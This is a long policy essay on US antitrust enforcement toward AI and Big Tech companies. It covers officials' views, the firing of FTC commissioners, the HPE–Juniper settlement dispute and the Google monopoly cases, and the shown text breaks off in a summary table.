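Dozens of AI labs can compete and still all depend on one chip supplier, so an enforcer who counted only the labs would miss that supplier's power.

Kanter and Khan put the argument in writing on July 23, 2024, together with the heads of the European and British competition authorities. Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, described three risks:

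- A small number of companies could exploit bottlenecks in chips, computing, data and expertise.
- Companies already powerful in digital markets could extend that power into AI, partly through their control of distribution.
- Large companies could use partnerships and investments to weaken or co-opt potential rivals.

The four officials accepted that some partnerships do no harm. They proposed three principles for keeping the market open: fair dealing, interoperability (products from different companies working together) and choice. Dominant companies often say they must keep their systems closed to protect privacy or security, and the officials promised to examine such claims closely. They also warned that if only a few AI companies buy writing, music and images, those companies could use their power as buyers, which economists call monopsony, to underpay the people who create the work.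 American speeches on the subject rarely raise this concern.

None of this was binding. Each authority kept its own laws and made its own decisions, and Mintz (2024), a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that the statement did not mention specific enforcement actions. The statement's main commitment was to use existing powers before harms became "entrenched or irreversible".

Two days later, Khan made the argument to startup founders in San Francisco in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024), a speech at the startup investor Y Combinator. She praised the firm's head, Garry Tan, as a "fierce advocate for little tech companies" and said open-weight models could make startups less dependent on closed labs and cloud companies. Slater said much the same a year later.

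Tim Wu wanted competition policy to involve more than the two antitrust agencies. He worked on it in the White House until January 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so his work there dealt more with the whole economy than with AI. He was a main author of President Biden's executive order of July 2021, which set out 72 actions for more than a dozen agencies. The order singled out dominant internet platforms for their serial mergers, purchases of young competitors and collection of data. It also covered hearing aids and railroads.

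Wu reasoned that antitrust suits are slow and address one company's conduct at a time, while another agency can sometimes open a market by changing a rule. For example, after the government let shops sell hearing aids without a prescription, new sellers could enter the market without anyone suing the existing ones. But a president can end a policy that rests on an executive order, and Trump revoked this order in August 2025.

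Wu also has a political reason for dispersing economic power. In the Chicago Booth podcast interview *Are Big Tech's Regulators 'Cowards'?*, the host recalled him saying that the combined concentration of government and tech power seriously threatens human liberty. Several of Trump's advisers have said something similar. The argument has the same legal weakness whether Wu or they make it, because a court would still ask about market power and exclusion.

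### Republican support for Khan's approach

JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, praised Khan at a technology policy event in Washington in February 2024. He said she was one of the few people in the Biden administration doing "a pretty good job", mostly because she took a broader view of competition than price alone. The same month, he called for the government to break up Google on political grounds, because he thought a progressive company had too much control over the information Americans see.

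Reason's *Will Antitrust Policy Smother the Power of AI?* describes Republican senators also openly praising some of Biden's most progressive enforcers, and attributes the change to conservative anger about Big Tech's political bias. If that is right, the agreement between the parties may be shallow. A conservative who wants to break up Google because of its politics, rather than its exclusive contracts, could lose interest once its politics change.

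Trump himself was less sure about break-ups. In October 2024, the editor-in-chief of Bloomberg News asked him whether Google should be broken up. Trump made the censorship complaint, saying that Google treated him unfairly. But he also made the standard argument for restraint, worrying that a break-up might destroy a company that China feared. He suggested that the government could make Google fairer without splitting it.

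That December, Trump mentioned competition in his post about Slater. A day later, he wrote that David Sacks would steer the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship" but did not mention competition between companies. Roll Call noted that Trump did not mention the Google search case, in which his own Justice Department would soon have to argue for a remedy. Slater went on to talk largely about markets and Sacks about speech, as the two posts might have led readers to expect.

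### Slater's "America First" antitrust

Slater set out her philosophy in a speech at Notre Dame Law School in April 2025, a month after the Senate confirmed her. She called it "America First" antitrust and presented it as conservative. She argued that conservatives, who fear concentrated government power, should fear concentrated private power for the same reason. She promised to follow the text of the statutes and the courts' precedents. She preferred antitrust suits to regulation because a suit corrects one company's unlawful conduct, while a regulation burdens every company in the industry and may favor the largest.

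In the speech, Slater committed to bringing cases and to relying on the law as courts already interpret it. This is a more cautious approach to the law than that of the Neo-Brandeisians, who want courts to change their interpretation. In practice, the two approaches can lead to the same lawsuit. Slater, for example, took over the Google cases and continued to argue for break-ups.

She applied these ideas to AI in September 2025, at a competition law conference at Fordham University. According to the Dallas Express, she said antitrust could help AI innovation by keeping conditions fair for startups, ensuring that consumers have a choice, and going after specific anticompetitive conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) quotes her as saying that open models remove "a significant barrier to entry" for startups, provided they are "truly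 open". A startup that can build on a free model doesn't have to pay to train one, or depend on a lab that may later compete with it.

Slater left the Justice Department in February 2026 and returned to the subject that October in an essay for Commonplace, a conservative magazine. *Keep AI Open* (Welborn, 2026) reproduces the opening of the essay. Slater writes that federal debates about AI tend to be about its uses, its demand for electricity, or whether Congress should override state laws. She says the question for antitrust is competition within the AI stack. She calls AI "for the most part just another technology" and says it needs "quiet, nerdy analysis on a case-by-case basis".

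Slater expects this to disappoint anyone who wants a single AI competition policy for the whole administration, because "that is not how antitrust enforcement works". Wu had wanted something close to that. Slater objects partly on legal grounds, because whether conduct is illegal depends on the facts of each case, and a general policy can't settle those facts in advance. A drawback of her approach is that it depends on somebody being willing to bring cases, and she published the essay eight months after losing the power to bring them.

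The essay expresses more concern than its opening suggests. Bologa quotes passages in which Slater warns that the AI stack combines control of infrastructure, network effects, vertical integration and gatekeeping by platforms. (A network effect makes a product more valuable as more people use it.) Khan and Kanter listed much the same risks in 2024. Slater disagreed with them more about method and tone than about what the risks are. She says the goal is not to pick winners or slow progress, and neither Khan nor Kanter said it was.

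### Ferguson and Meador at the FTC

Andrew Ferguson has gone furthest in trying to address the censorship complaint through antitrust law. As a Republican commissioner in late 2024, he argued that the FTC should investigate whether platforms had colluded to suppress certain views, and whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott platforms over the content they allowed. In February 2025, a month after he became chairman, the FTC asked the public for accounts of "tech censorship". It suggested that platforms might be able to impose opaque or unpredictable rules on users because they faced too little competition.

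Both theories are legitimate in form but hard to prove. An agreement among advertisers to withhold business can violate section 1, and poor treatment of users can be a sign of monopoly. But platforms may adopt similar rules without agreeing to, because they face similar pressure from users, advertisers and governments. Advertisers may decide independently that they don't want their products shown next to offensive posts. And a user who dislikes one platform's rules can often post on another, which weakens the claim of monopoly.

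In a January 2025 statement, just before he became chairman, Ferguson wrote that the government should stop Big Tech from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI innovators, but should not rush to regulate AI. His concern about Big Tech and AI startups is close to the third risk in the joint statement.

Mark Meador, who joined the commission in April 2025, had helped draft legislation to break up Google's advertising business while working for Senator Mike Lee of Utah. A few weeks after joining, he published an essay on antitrust for conservatives, making a general case for enforcement that did not depend on AI or on anyone's politics. Like Slater, he argued that concentrated economic power can threaten liberty as concentrated political power does, and he rejected the idea that conservatives should trust markets to correct monopolies by themselves.

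Outside allies were blunter. Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, called Ferguson, Meador and Slater an "antitrust dream team" in *We need to break up Google's online advertisement monopoly*, a Fox News opinion piece, and predicted that the administration would dismantle Big Tech's power "board by board". He was describing what he hoped they would do, and none of the three had promised it.

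### David Sacks before he took office

David Sacks approached antitrust as a former chief operating officer of PayPal, which as a startup depended on larger companies that could have cut it off. Many of its customers bought and sold on eBay, which owned a competing payment service, and PayPal processed their payments over the Visa and Mastercard networks. In June 2021, when Khan became chair of the FTC, Sacks and his three co-hosts discussed her on their podcast, *All-In*. According to Summify's *E36*, an automated summary of the episode, Sacks's experience showed how a startup could use the threat of an antitrust complaint to keep its access to such gatekeepers.

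PayPal's experience is a practical example of the startup complaint. PayPal needed eBay to believe that excluding PayPal might bring in the government, but it didn't need a court to break up eBay. That belief would have helped PayPal little if nobody enforced the law.

The hosts also discussed Apple's 30% commission on app sales and whether to break up Big Tech. Some comments favored break-ups on the ground that startups would have better access to talent and markets, while others warned that government intervention would become political. The summary rarely identifies the speaker, so it is poor evidence of what Sacks thought about app stores or Khan.

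Sacks also complained about censorship by PayPal, years after he had left the company. In an interview with the investor Erik Torenberg, he objected that PayPal deferred to advocacy groups he considered partisan. Torenberg writes in *David Sacks' Intellectual Journey* that Sacks suspected executives of giving such groups "censorship power over political enemies" and receiving awards in return. His concern was about who may use a payment system, and he would presumably have had it even if PayPal had a dozen competitors with the same policy.

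Before Trump's second term, Sacks said his view was that "Google should be broken up", according to All-In Predictions (2025), a site that checks the hosts' forecasts. He thought it very likely that the next administration would at least investigate or pursue a break-up. The site counts the forecast as correct because the Justice Department continued to seek the sale of Chrome and of parts of Google's advertising business. But the department had begun both cases before Sacks had any role in government, so the outcome is not evidence of his influence.

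Sacks was just as firmly against regulating AI. When Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, Sacks wrote that America's one unparalleled asset had been innovation in a "completely free and unregulated market for software development", and that this had "just ended" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s nightmare*). The two positions are compatible if, as Slater thinks, antitrust, unlike regulation, keeps markets free. Goldman also reports that Sacks accused OpenAI of having gone from "nonprofit philanthropy to piranha for-profit company", and that his firm, Craft Ventures, had invested in Elon Musk's xAI, an OpenAI competitor.

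That investment mattered once he had a government post. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024) reported that he would not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but would have to stay out of matters that could affect his holdings. His general views on AI competition could still benefit companies he had invested in, which is a reason to check those views against the evidence but doesn't make them wrong.

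### Sacks in office

Sacks made his fullest statement on AI competition as White House czar in an August 2025 post on X. He argued that the market was in a "Goldilocks" state, with five American companies competing vigorously on frontier models, and wrote that the country had so far "avoided a monopolistic outcome that vests all power and control in a single entity". He acknowledged that the race could change. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarized his view that several strong models had diffused power.

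In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks said he thought the most likely dystopia was one in which corporate and state power combined and the government used AI companies to censor and control people. That would be harder with several strong companies than with one. This is his best answer to the objection that antitrust law shouldn't deal with censorship. Competition won't stop any particular company from censoring, but it gives people alternatives, and an official would have to pressure several companies instead of one.

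Sacks's post described frontier models accurately, since the labs were overtaking one another, but it is less informative about the rest of the stack. Even among models, five equal competitors would have a concentration index of 2,000, above the threshold of 1,800, and a merger of any two would raise it by 800. Big Tech companies own some of the labs and rent computing to others. Someone worried about bottlenecks could accept everything Sacks wrote about models and still want to investigate the companies lower in the stack.

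Sacks cited the same count of competitors in November 2025 to rule out a federal bailout of AI companies. "If one fails, others will take its place," he wrote in a post reported by WMBD Radio. His argument requires real competition, because a government can let a company fail only if its customers can go elsewhere. Senator Elizabeth Warren still wrote to Sacks and Kratsios later that month to ask whether the administration planned to support OpenAI and other AI companies with public money, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025).

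Sacks's most conventional antitrust argument while in office was about television. In December 2025, the *All-In* hosts discussed competing plans to buy Warner Bros. Discovery. SpokenGoods' *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, another automated summary, reports that Sacks thought a purchase by Netflix raised the more serious antitrust concerns, because Netflix already led in streaming and the deal could leave actors and writers with worse terms. Like an enforcer, he reasoned from a company's market position to its effect on the people who sell to it. The same reasoning would apply to a cloud company that bought a frontier AI lab.

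### Sacks since March 2026

After Sacks stepped down as czar and became co-chair of the president's science council, he increasingly aimed his warnings about competition at Anthropic. In July 2026 he objected to proposals to label Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft. He said that American companies build on those models and that the label would "put a dagger through the heart" of open-source AI in the United States. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports two of his examples, the startup Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which he said had both started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. He said Anthropic took its position because it wanted to avoid competition.

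The claim about startups is plausible, since losing a cheap input would raise their costs. The claim about Anthropic's motive is harder to test, because a lab that believed rivals had copied its models would want them labeled whether or not it feared competition. This also isn't an antitrust claim in the usual sense, since the law generally protects companies that ask the government for rules, even rules that would hurt their competitors.

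That summer Sacks also said that if AI had to have a regulator, he would prefer a self-regulatory organization, run by the industry itself, to a new agency that would become "a DMV for AI". StationLM's *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg* quotes him as saying that it should deal only with truly catastrophic risks and "should not become a speech regulator". He had extended his concern about censorship from social networks to AI oversight. In August he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to keep out smaller rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed his account of what Amodei had said.

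Two of his other positions from 2026 concern separate disputes. In June he opposed government stakes in AI companies, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. In September he told labs that wanted to slow down to do so without asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

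Sacks's views have been fairly consistent. He dislikes gatekeepers, wants several strong competitors, and distrusts any arrangement that lets officials and companies control speech together. But the company he regards as the main threat has changed. He once wanted to break up Google. Since March 2026 he has directed his most pointed accusations of trying to limit competition at Anthropic, which had no product on sale when he and his co-hosts discussed Khan's appointment in 2021.

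### Kratsios and Krishnan

Michael Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sriram Krishnan helped to write. The plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure that they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". This recommendation covered consumer protection as well as competition and named no case, but it committed the White House to the view that some enforcement could do more harm than good. The plan also favored open models, which Slater cited as a way to help startups.

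Krishnan has described success in the AI race as worldwide market share for American chips and models. That goal is in tension with antitrust law, which treats a very large share as a possible sign of monopoly. The two are compatible if many American companies divide the share, but a policy based only on the national total gives officials no reason to care how it is divided.

### The case for restraint

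Defenders of restraint argue that the feared monopoly has not appeared. Truth on the Market's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* compares the sector to a street fight and points out that OpenAI, the most visible company in consumer AI, is not part of Big Tech. Khan's 2023 essay warned that AI could strengthen already dominant companies. On this evidence, it has done so less than she feared, at least in the market for AI models.

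They also defend the partnerships that the joint statement raised concerns about. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) argues that these deals most likely reflect an efficient division of labor, in which large platforms supply money and computing while independent developers concentrate on models and applications. If enforcers discouraged such deals, a startup might lose the only backer able to pay for its training runs, which would leave the platforms' own labs with fewer rivals.

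Both arguments rest on a judgment about how long mistakes last. If the government wrongly leaves a company alone, its high profits may attract competitors who correct the error, but if a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, every company may have to avoid it for years. Khan and her allies dispute the first claim. They say data, distribution and network effects can protect a dominant company long after its profits should have attracted rivals, as they believe happened in search. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) makes this case for AI, arguing that Big Tech grew on an open internet and then built closed systems on top of it. The case for restraint therefore depends largely on how quickly competition corrects mistakes in each layer of the AI stack, and the record so far supports restraint more for models than for chips.

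The argument about China is that frontier AI requires enormous scale and antitrust enforcement breaks up scale, so enforcement would make the United States lose ground to China. Google has used this argument in its own defense. As the remedies trial in the search case began in April 2025, one of its executives said the government's plans would hurt the country's "technological leadership", according to ITPro's *Google breakup plans would ‘hurt America’s consumers, economy, and technological leadership’*. Slater rejected such arguments early in her tenure. PYMNTS's *DOJ Antitrust Chief Wary of Looser Rules for AI* (2025) reports that she criticized large technology companies for invoking national security against antitrust enforcement in AI.

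Khan (2024) had already answered the argument at greater length in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, a speech at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. She warned against protecting national champions, using the example of Boeing, which bought its last American rival in large passenger jets in 1997 and later had serious quality failures. She argued that a country that depends on one company is exposed to that company's mistakes.

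Jack Corrigan, a policy researcher, gives a reason specific to AI in an interview with The Capitol Forum. He says that established companies tend to invest in small improvements to what they already sell, while AI has advanced through a series of breakthroughs, each of which eventually stops producing gains. He argues that a country that relied too heavily on incumbents would see fewer breakthroughs. The history of language models partly supports him. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's models, in 2017, but OpenAI turned it into a product used by hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI did so with billions of dollars from Microsoft, however, so the episode also supports Barnett's point about partnerships.

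## Who decides which cases are brought

White House advisers can't file or drop antitrust cases, so an adviser who wants the government to break up Google, or to leave it alone, has to work through someone who can. The president may appoint officials who share the adviser's view, fire officials who don't, or issue an order. The Justice Department's leaders may also overrule the Antitrust Division. Trump's administration has done all of these things, most visibly in a merger case about office Wi-Fi.

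### Appointments and removals

Presidents have long been able to fire the head of the Antitrust Division for any reason. FTC commissioners used to have more protection. The FTC Act lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The commission normally has five members, no more than three of them from one party. A new president could choose the chair and in time gain a majority, but could not fire the other party's commissioners over policy disagreements.

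In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes their termination letters, which called their continued service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". Both sued, though Bedoya later withdrew to look for other work. A federal judge ruled for Slaughter in July. In September the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, warning that the president could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

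The Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*, a law firm's summary, explains that the majority relied on the "Decision of 1789", when James Madison and others in the first Congress endorsed the president's power to remove executive officers at will. The Court had affirmed that power in *Myers v. United States* in 1926. In *Humphrey's Executor*, in 1935, it declined to apply *Myers* to FTC commissioners because it found that they exercised no executive power. That finding is hard to square with the agency's power to investigate companies and sue them. The ruling does not extend to every agency. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court did not let Trump remove a member of the Federal Reserve's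 board.

FTC commissioners still vote on each complaint, but the president can now fire a commissioner for voting against his wishes, which gives the White House a great deal of power over the commission. This doesn't show that Trump has dictated a vote on any AI company, and the termination letters didn't cite any case as the reason. Removing the minority members also deprives outsiders of their published dissents, which revealed what the majority had decided not to do. Andrew Ferguson built his reputation on tech censorship through such dissents when he was a Republican commissioner under Biden.

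### Presidential orders and the AI Action Plan

Presidential orders usually set priorities and leave the choice of cases to the agencies. Biden's 2021 competition order told executive departments to act but only "encouraged" the FTC's chair to do so, in deference to the commission's independence. In a February 2025 order, Trump required independent agencies to consult the White House on their priorities and barred executive branch employees from advancing legal interpretations that contradict the president's or the attorney general's. Since the Slaughter ruling, the president can fire an FTC commissioner who ignores that order.

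A president can also ask for an investigation in public, which makes the link between his preference and an enforcement decision easier to see than it usually is. In November 2025 Trump called on the Justice Department to investigate the largest meatpackers, and Attorney General Pam Bondi said an investigation was under way.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden. It also recommended a review of the commission's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions from cases that were already over. The FTC was to seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

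The review's best-known result came in December 2025, when the FTC cited the Action Plan in setting aside an order against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing tool. In 2024 the FTC had alleged that subscribers could use the tool to produce fake customer reviews, and Rytr had accepted an order not to sell a review-writing service. But Ferguson had voted against that order, so he may have wanted to undo it anyway. It was also a consumer protection case, with no bearing on competition between AI companies. It is hard to know whether the review ended any antitrust investigation, because FTC investigations are confidential and the agency often closes them without an announcement.

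### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper settlement

The fullest record of Justice Department leaders overruling the Antitrust Division concerns Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sell wireless networks to large organizations. The department sued to block the deal in January 2025, days after Trump took office. Most of what is known about the case comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails, draft settlements and sworn testimony.

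According to the complaint, Cisco led the market, HPE was second and Juniper third, and the three together had over 70% of sales. Juniper's share of the North American market had grown from 1.7% in 2019 to 10.7% in 2024, after it bought Mist, a startup whose software uses machine learning to find faults in a network. HPE responded by starting an internal program called "Beat Mist". The government's expert said the merger would raise the market's concentration index by 343 points, to 3,874, well above the level at which the agencies presume a merger illegal.

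The division was still not certain to win the case, because the combined company would have had about 27% of the market, below the 30% at which the Supreme Court presumes a merger illegal. The order also mentions that the division's staff may have recommended against suing.

In January 2025 HPE hired three people with connections to the new administration:

- William Levi had recommended candidates for senior posts in the Justice Department. He testified that his lists "probably" included Gail Slater, Stanley Woodward and Chad Mizelle, the attorney general's chief of staff.
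- Mike Davis, the activist who had praised Slater as part of an "antitrust dream team", had been her friend for at least eight years. His first public reaction to the lawsuit was to applaud it.
- Arthur Schwartz, a lobbyist, reportedly had ties to Vice President Vance and the director of the CIA.

In April, Davis discussed a settlement with Slater and her deputy Omeed Assefi. HPE's representatives later met Assefi at a private club in Washington, and the company's chief operating officer, John Schultz, left believing they had a deal. The division's other officials disagreed and wanted HPE to sell a large part of what it was buying. The two sides exchanged offers for the next two months.

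| Date in 2025 | Who proposed it | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | HPE | License Mist's AI source code; promises on US jobs and education |
| May 16 | Antitrust Division | Sell Juniper's office-networking business and all of Mist |
| June 4 | HPE | License the code; sell Instant On, an HPE business aimed at smaller companies |
| June 10 | Antitrust Division | Sell Juniper's office-networking business and Mist, including its source code |
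| June 26 | HPE | License the code; limit price increases for a year |
| June 27, early morning | HPE | License the code; sell Instant On; limit price increases; invest in the US |
| June 27, final | HPE and department leaders | License the code; sell Instant On |

The final terms were broadly the ones HPE had offered on June 4. Roger Alford, Slater's principal deputy, says that at a meeting the next day the division told HPE that selling Instant On was "inadequate, to say the least". Instant On had about 0.1% of the market. HPE says the officials called the offer an improvement, but agrees that they didn't accept it.

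Between the two dates, HPE had taken its case to officials above the division. Slater had said she wanted no more contact with HPE's lobbyists. On June 18 Levi and Schultz met Mizelle, who passed the negotiations to Woodward, then acting associate attorney general. Woodward and HPE reached a deal less than two weeks before the trial was due to start. HPE sent Woodward a draft of the department's public statement on how the settlement would affect competition. William Rinner, the division's head of merger enforcement, testified that the department changed little of substance in the draft apart from removing the promise on prices.

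In July the department fired Alford and Rinner for "insubordination". Alford testified that he was told afterward that the firing was punishment for objecting to the settlement. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a superior may regard persistent objection as insubordination. In an August 2025 speech in Aspen, which MLex published, Alford said that Bondi had delegated authority to Mizelle and Woodward and that the two did not share her commitment to the rule of law. He later told a House committee in written testimony that they had settled the case "on the cheap as a result of influence peddling".

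In defending the settlement, the department said that the license would give a rival the technology that had made Juniper a strong competitor, and that Woodward had discussed the case with the division throughout June. Neither HPE nor the department seriously disputed the states' account of who met whom, or that the leadership overrode the division.

Why it did so is less certain. Possible explanations include lobbying, the risk of losing at trial, and national security. Schwartz and Schultz had also met senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department, and intelligence officials reportedly supported the merger. HPE argued that the country would be safer with a stronger American networking company, but Slater rejected that argument, as she had rejected similar ones from Big Tech. The evidence on Davis's methods is also uneven. Alford gave secondhand testimony that Slater told him Davis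 had threatened, in a phone call, to destroy her job if she didn't approve the settlement.

### The court's review

Twelve states and the District of Columbia intervened in the Tunney Act review of the settlement and spent nearly three months collecting documents and testimony. Judge P. Casey Pitts still approved the settlement on August 12, 2026.

Pitts found that both sides had broken the act's disclosure rules. HPE had not reported Schwartz's contacts with department leaders or its own meetings with national security officials. The department had told the public that a full trial was the only alternative it considered, when it had also considered larger sales, price limits and HPE's investment promises. Pitts held that these failures had caused no lasting harm because the states had revealed the missing facts. He also held that he could not reject a settlement solely because of how the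 parties had reached it.

Pitts wrote that blocking the merger would clearly be better for competition than approving the settlement, but he could not order that. If he rejected the settlement, the department might lose at trial, or it might drop the case, which the Tunney Act gives a judge no power to prevent. HPE would then keep Juniper without conditions. The settlement's terms, a small business and a software license, were limited but better than that outcome.

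The reasoning is sound on the facts, but it makes a weak settlement easier to justify the less willing the department is to try its own case. The Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reported that legal experts were asking whether the act had become a dead letter. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the decision disappointing and said the court had approved the deal "under duress". Gibson Dunn, the firm that represented HPE, emphasized that Pitts had rejected all of the states' substantive objections. Pitts did reject them, but he also wrote that without the states the public would never have known that the leadership overrode the division's staff. The ruling left the states free to challenge the merger in their own suit.

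Congress passed the act because of a similar episode. In 1971 the Nixon administration settled a case against the conglomerate ITT, which had supposedly offered to help pay for the Republican convention. Democrats did not always keep politics out either. The Bloomberg Law opinion column *Antitrust Enforcement to Survive Through States, Private Parties* says Obama's Justice Department dropped its challenge to the merger of American Airlines and US Airways in 2013 after heavy lobbying, including by Rahm Emanuel, then the mayor of Chicago. In return, the airlines gave up some airport slots. The HPE case is unusual mainly because so much of the bargaining became public.

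### Slater's departure and Woodward's takeover

Slater left on February 12, 2026, days after Mark Hamer, one of her senior deputies, resigned. She announced it as her own decision, but *Exit Stage Antitrust*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, says it was widely reported that the White House had asked her to resign. According to Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026), she had lost a series of disputes with officials who favored lighter enforcement, and Bondi had overruled her on a personnel decision the week before she left. The division was then weeks away from trying its monopoly case against the ticketing company Live Nation, which department leaders wanted to settle. The department settled the case in March.

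Davis had recommended Slater for the job, and he later admitted recommending that the Trump administration fire her, the Washington Examiner reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren said her removal "looks like corruption". Davis replied that the charge was based on a misunderstanding of how antitrust litigation works. The Wall Street Journal interviewed more than three dozen people and found that Davis had pressed antitrust officials to approve his clients' deals and gone over their heads when they refused. Techdirt's *WSJ* (2026), a hostile commentary on that investigation, quotes him as calling himself "the best fixer in Washington, period".

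His lobbying is therefore well documented, partly by his own account, but its effect on Slater's job is an inference. She had quarreled with her superiors over several cases and might have lost their support even without his lobbying, and a lobbyist has a business reason to boast of his influence.

Assefi, who had met HPE at the club, ran the division after her. In the second week of June 2026, Todd Blanche signed a memo letting Woodward exercise the powers of the division's head, as Rajan (2026) reported for Reuters, citing MLex. Law360 noted that Woodward took over without a formal announcement or consultation with the Senate.

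In 2025 HPE had to persuade Woodward to overrule the division. With Woodward in direct charge, a company that persuades him no longer needs him to overrule anyone, and one that fails can appeal only to the department's top two officials. This arrangement makes it clearer who is responsible for each decision, and it also makes the kind of disagreement that produced the HPE record less likely.

Woodward also controls the division's staff. CBS News reported that in October 2026 he urged antitrust lawyers to take temporary posts in a new fraud division. On December 7 the department ordered nearly all of the division's lawyers to help defend it against lawsuits by detained immigrants, according to CBS News' *DOJ's No. 3 orders antitrust lawyers to assist with immigration detention lawsuits*. Even part-time, this work will leave them less time for merger reviews and the long monopoly cases against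 technology companies, so the administration can reduce enforcement without deciding to drop any case.

### Who should have the last word

Woodward answered his critics at Fordham in September 2026. He said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, whom voters elect. On this view, career lawyers may advise, but the people who answer to the president must decide, because otherwise voters could not change how the government enforces the law.

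The Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC supports his view of who has the final say, but his argument fits the HPE case less well. Slater, Alford and Rinner were political appointees too, so the dispute was between two groups of the president's own people. The Senate had confirmed Slater but had not yet confirmed Woodward when he overruled her.

The critics are mostly concerned with the reasons for a decision. Testifying to Congress in May 2026, Alford cited the department's own principle that its legal judgments must be "impartial and insulated from political influence". In a speech published as the Colorado Attorney General's Office's *2026 ABA Antitrust Spring Meeting* (2026), Phil Weiser, the state's attorney general, cited the example of Edward Levi, who rebuilt the department after Watergate by deciding cases on the merits and treating everyone equally. The department's principle allows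 a superior to overrule the staff because their case is weak, but not because the company hired the right lobbyist. Outsiders can rarely tell which has happened. This uncertainty is worst for startups, which seldom have well-connected advisers to represent them in Washington.

Woodward also wants the states to do less. *DOJ pushes back against state antitrust enforcement* (Primack, 2026) quotes him as saying that when a merger is national, "we expect to lead". Almost every AI merger is national. The department had just cleared Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery without conditions, and it backed Paramount's request that the states challenging the deal post a $1.88 billion bond. Few states could easily afford to bring cases if they had to post bonds that large. Woodward accused some state attorneys general of "gamesmanship", but they are also accountable to voters, who elect them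 directly in most states.

### Advisers' financial interests

Federal law makes it a crime for officials, including part-time ones such as David Sacks, to work on a particular matter that affects their own finances. An antitrust case against a company they own shares in would be a clear example, while broad advice on technology policy often falls outside the rule. The government may waive it if it judges the interest too small to affect the official's work. In 2025 the White House gave Sacks such waivers for both cryptocurrency and AI, which loosened the expectation that he would stay out of matters touching his investments. (These ethics waivers are separate from antitrust exemptions, which the press also calls waivers.)

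Before Sacks took office, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked in *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) how far his business interests would shape policy. It noted that he would stay with his venture fund and had launched Glue, an AI work-chat app, that year. These facts establish a conflict of interest, but they do not show that he influenced an antitrust case. The HPE order identifies many people who tried to affect that settlement but does not mention Sacks.

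In an October 2026 letter, Woodward warned the American Bar Association that it could face antitrust trouble over a rule that he said restricted his side job, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ escalates war on lawyers' group over top official's side gig* (2026), which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. The letter shows a conflict of interest, because Woodward was using the authority of his office in a dispute that affected him personally. The rule may still deserve scrutiny, since professional associations sometimes restrain competition.

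The president's science council gives several technology executives a formal way to advise the White House. Mitchell quotes the White House as saying that the council would focus on what emerging technologies mean for American workers. The members Trump named in March 2026 include Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had already been sued by the FTC for monopolization, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has since faced a Justice Department inquiry into its purchase of Hugging Face. The council has no power over cases, and its members had other ways to reach the president before they joined. A seat gives them regular contact with Sacks and Kratsios, but it isn't evidence that any of them sought or received help with an investigation.

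## The monopoly cases against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple

Trump's second administration inherited five federal monopoly cases against four Big Tech companies. The government filed two in the last months of his first term, one against Google over search and one against Meta, and the other three under Biden. None of the five has led to a break-up so far. Google lost both its cases but kept the businesses the government wanted it to sell. Meta won at trial, and Amazon and Apple have not yet gone to trial. An FTC investigation of Microsoft, the fifth Big Tech company, has not led to a suit.

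| Case | Who filed it, and when | Ruling | Remedy | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | Justice Department and 11 states, October 2020 (Trump) | Google liable, August 2024 | Behavioral, September 2025 | Both sides are appealing |
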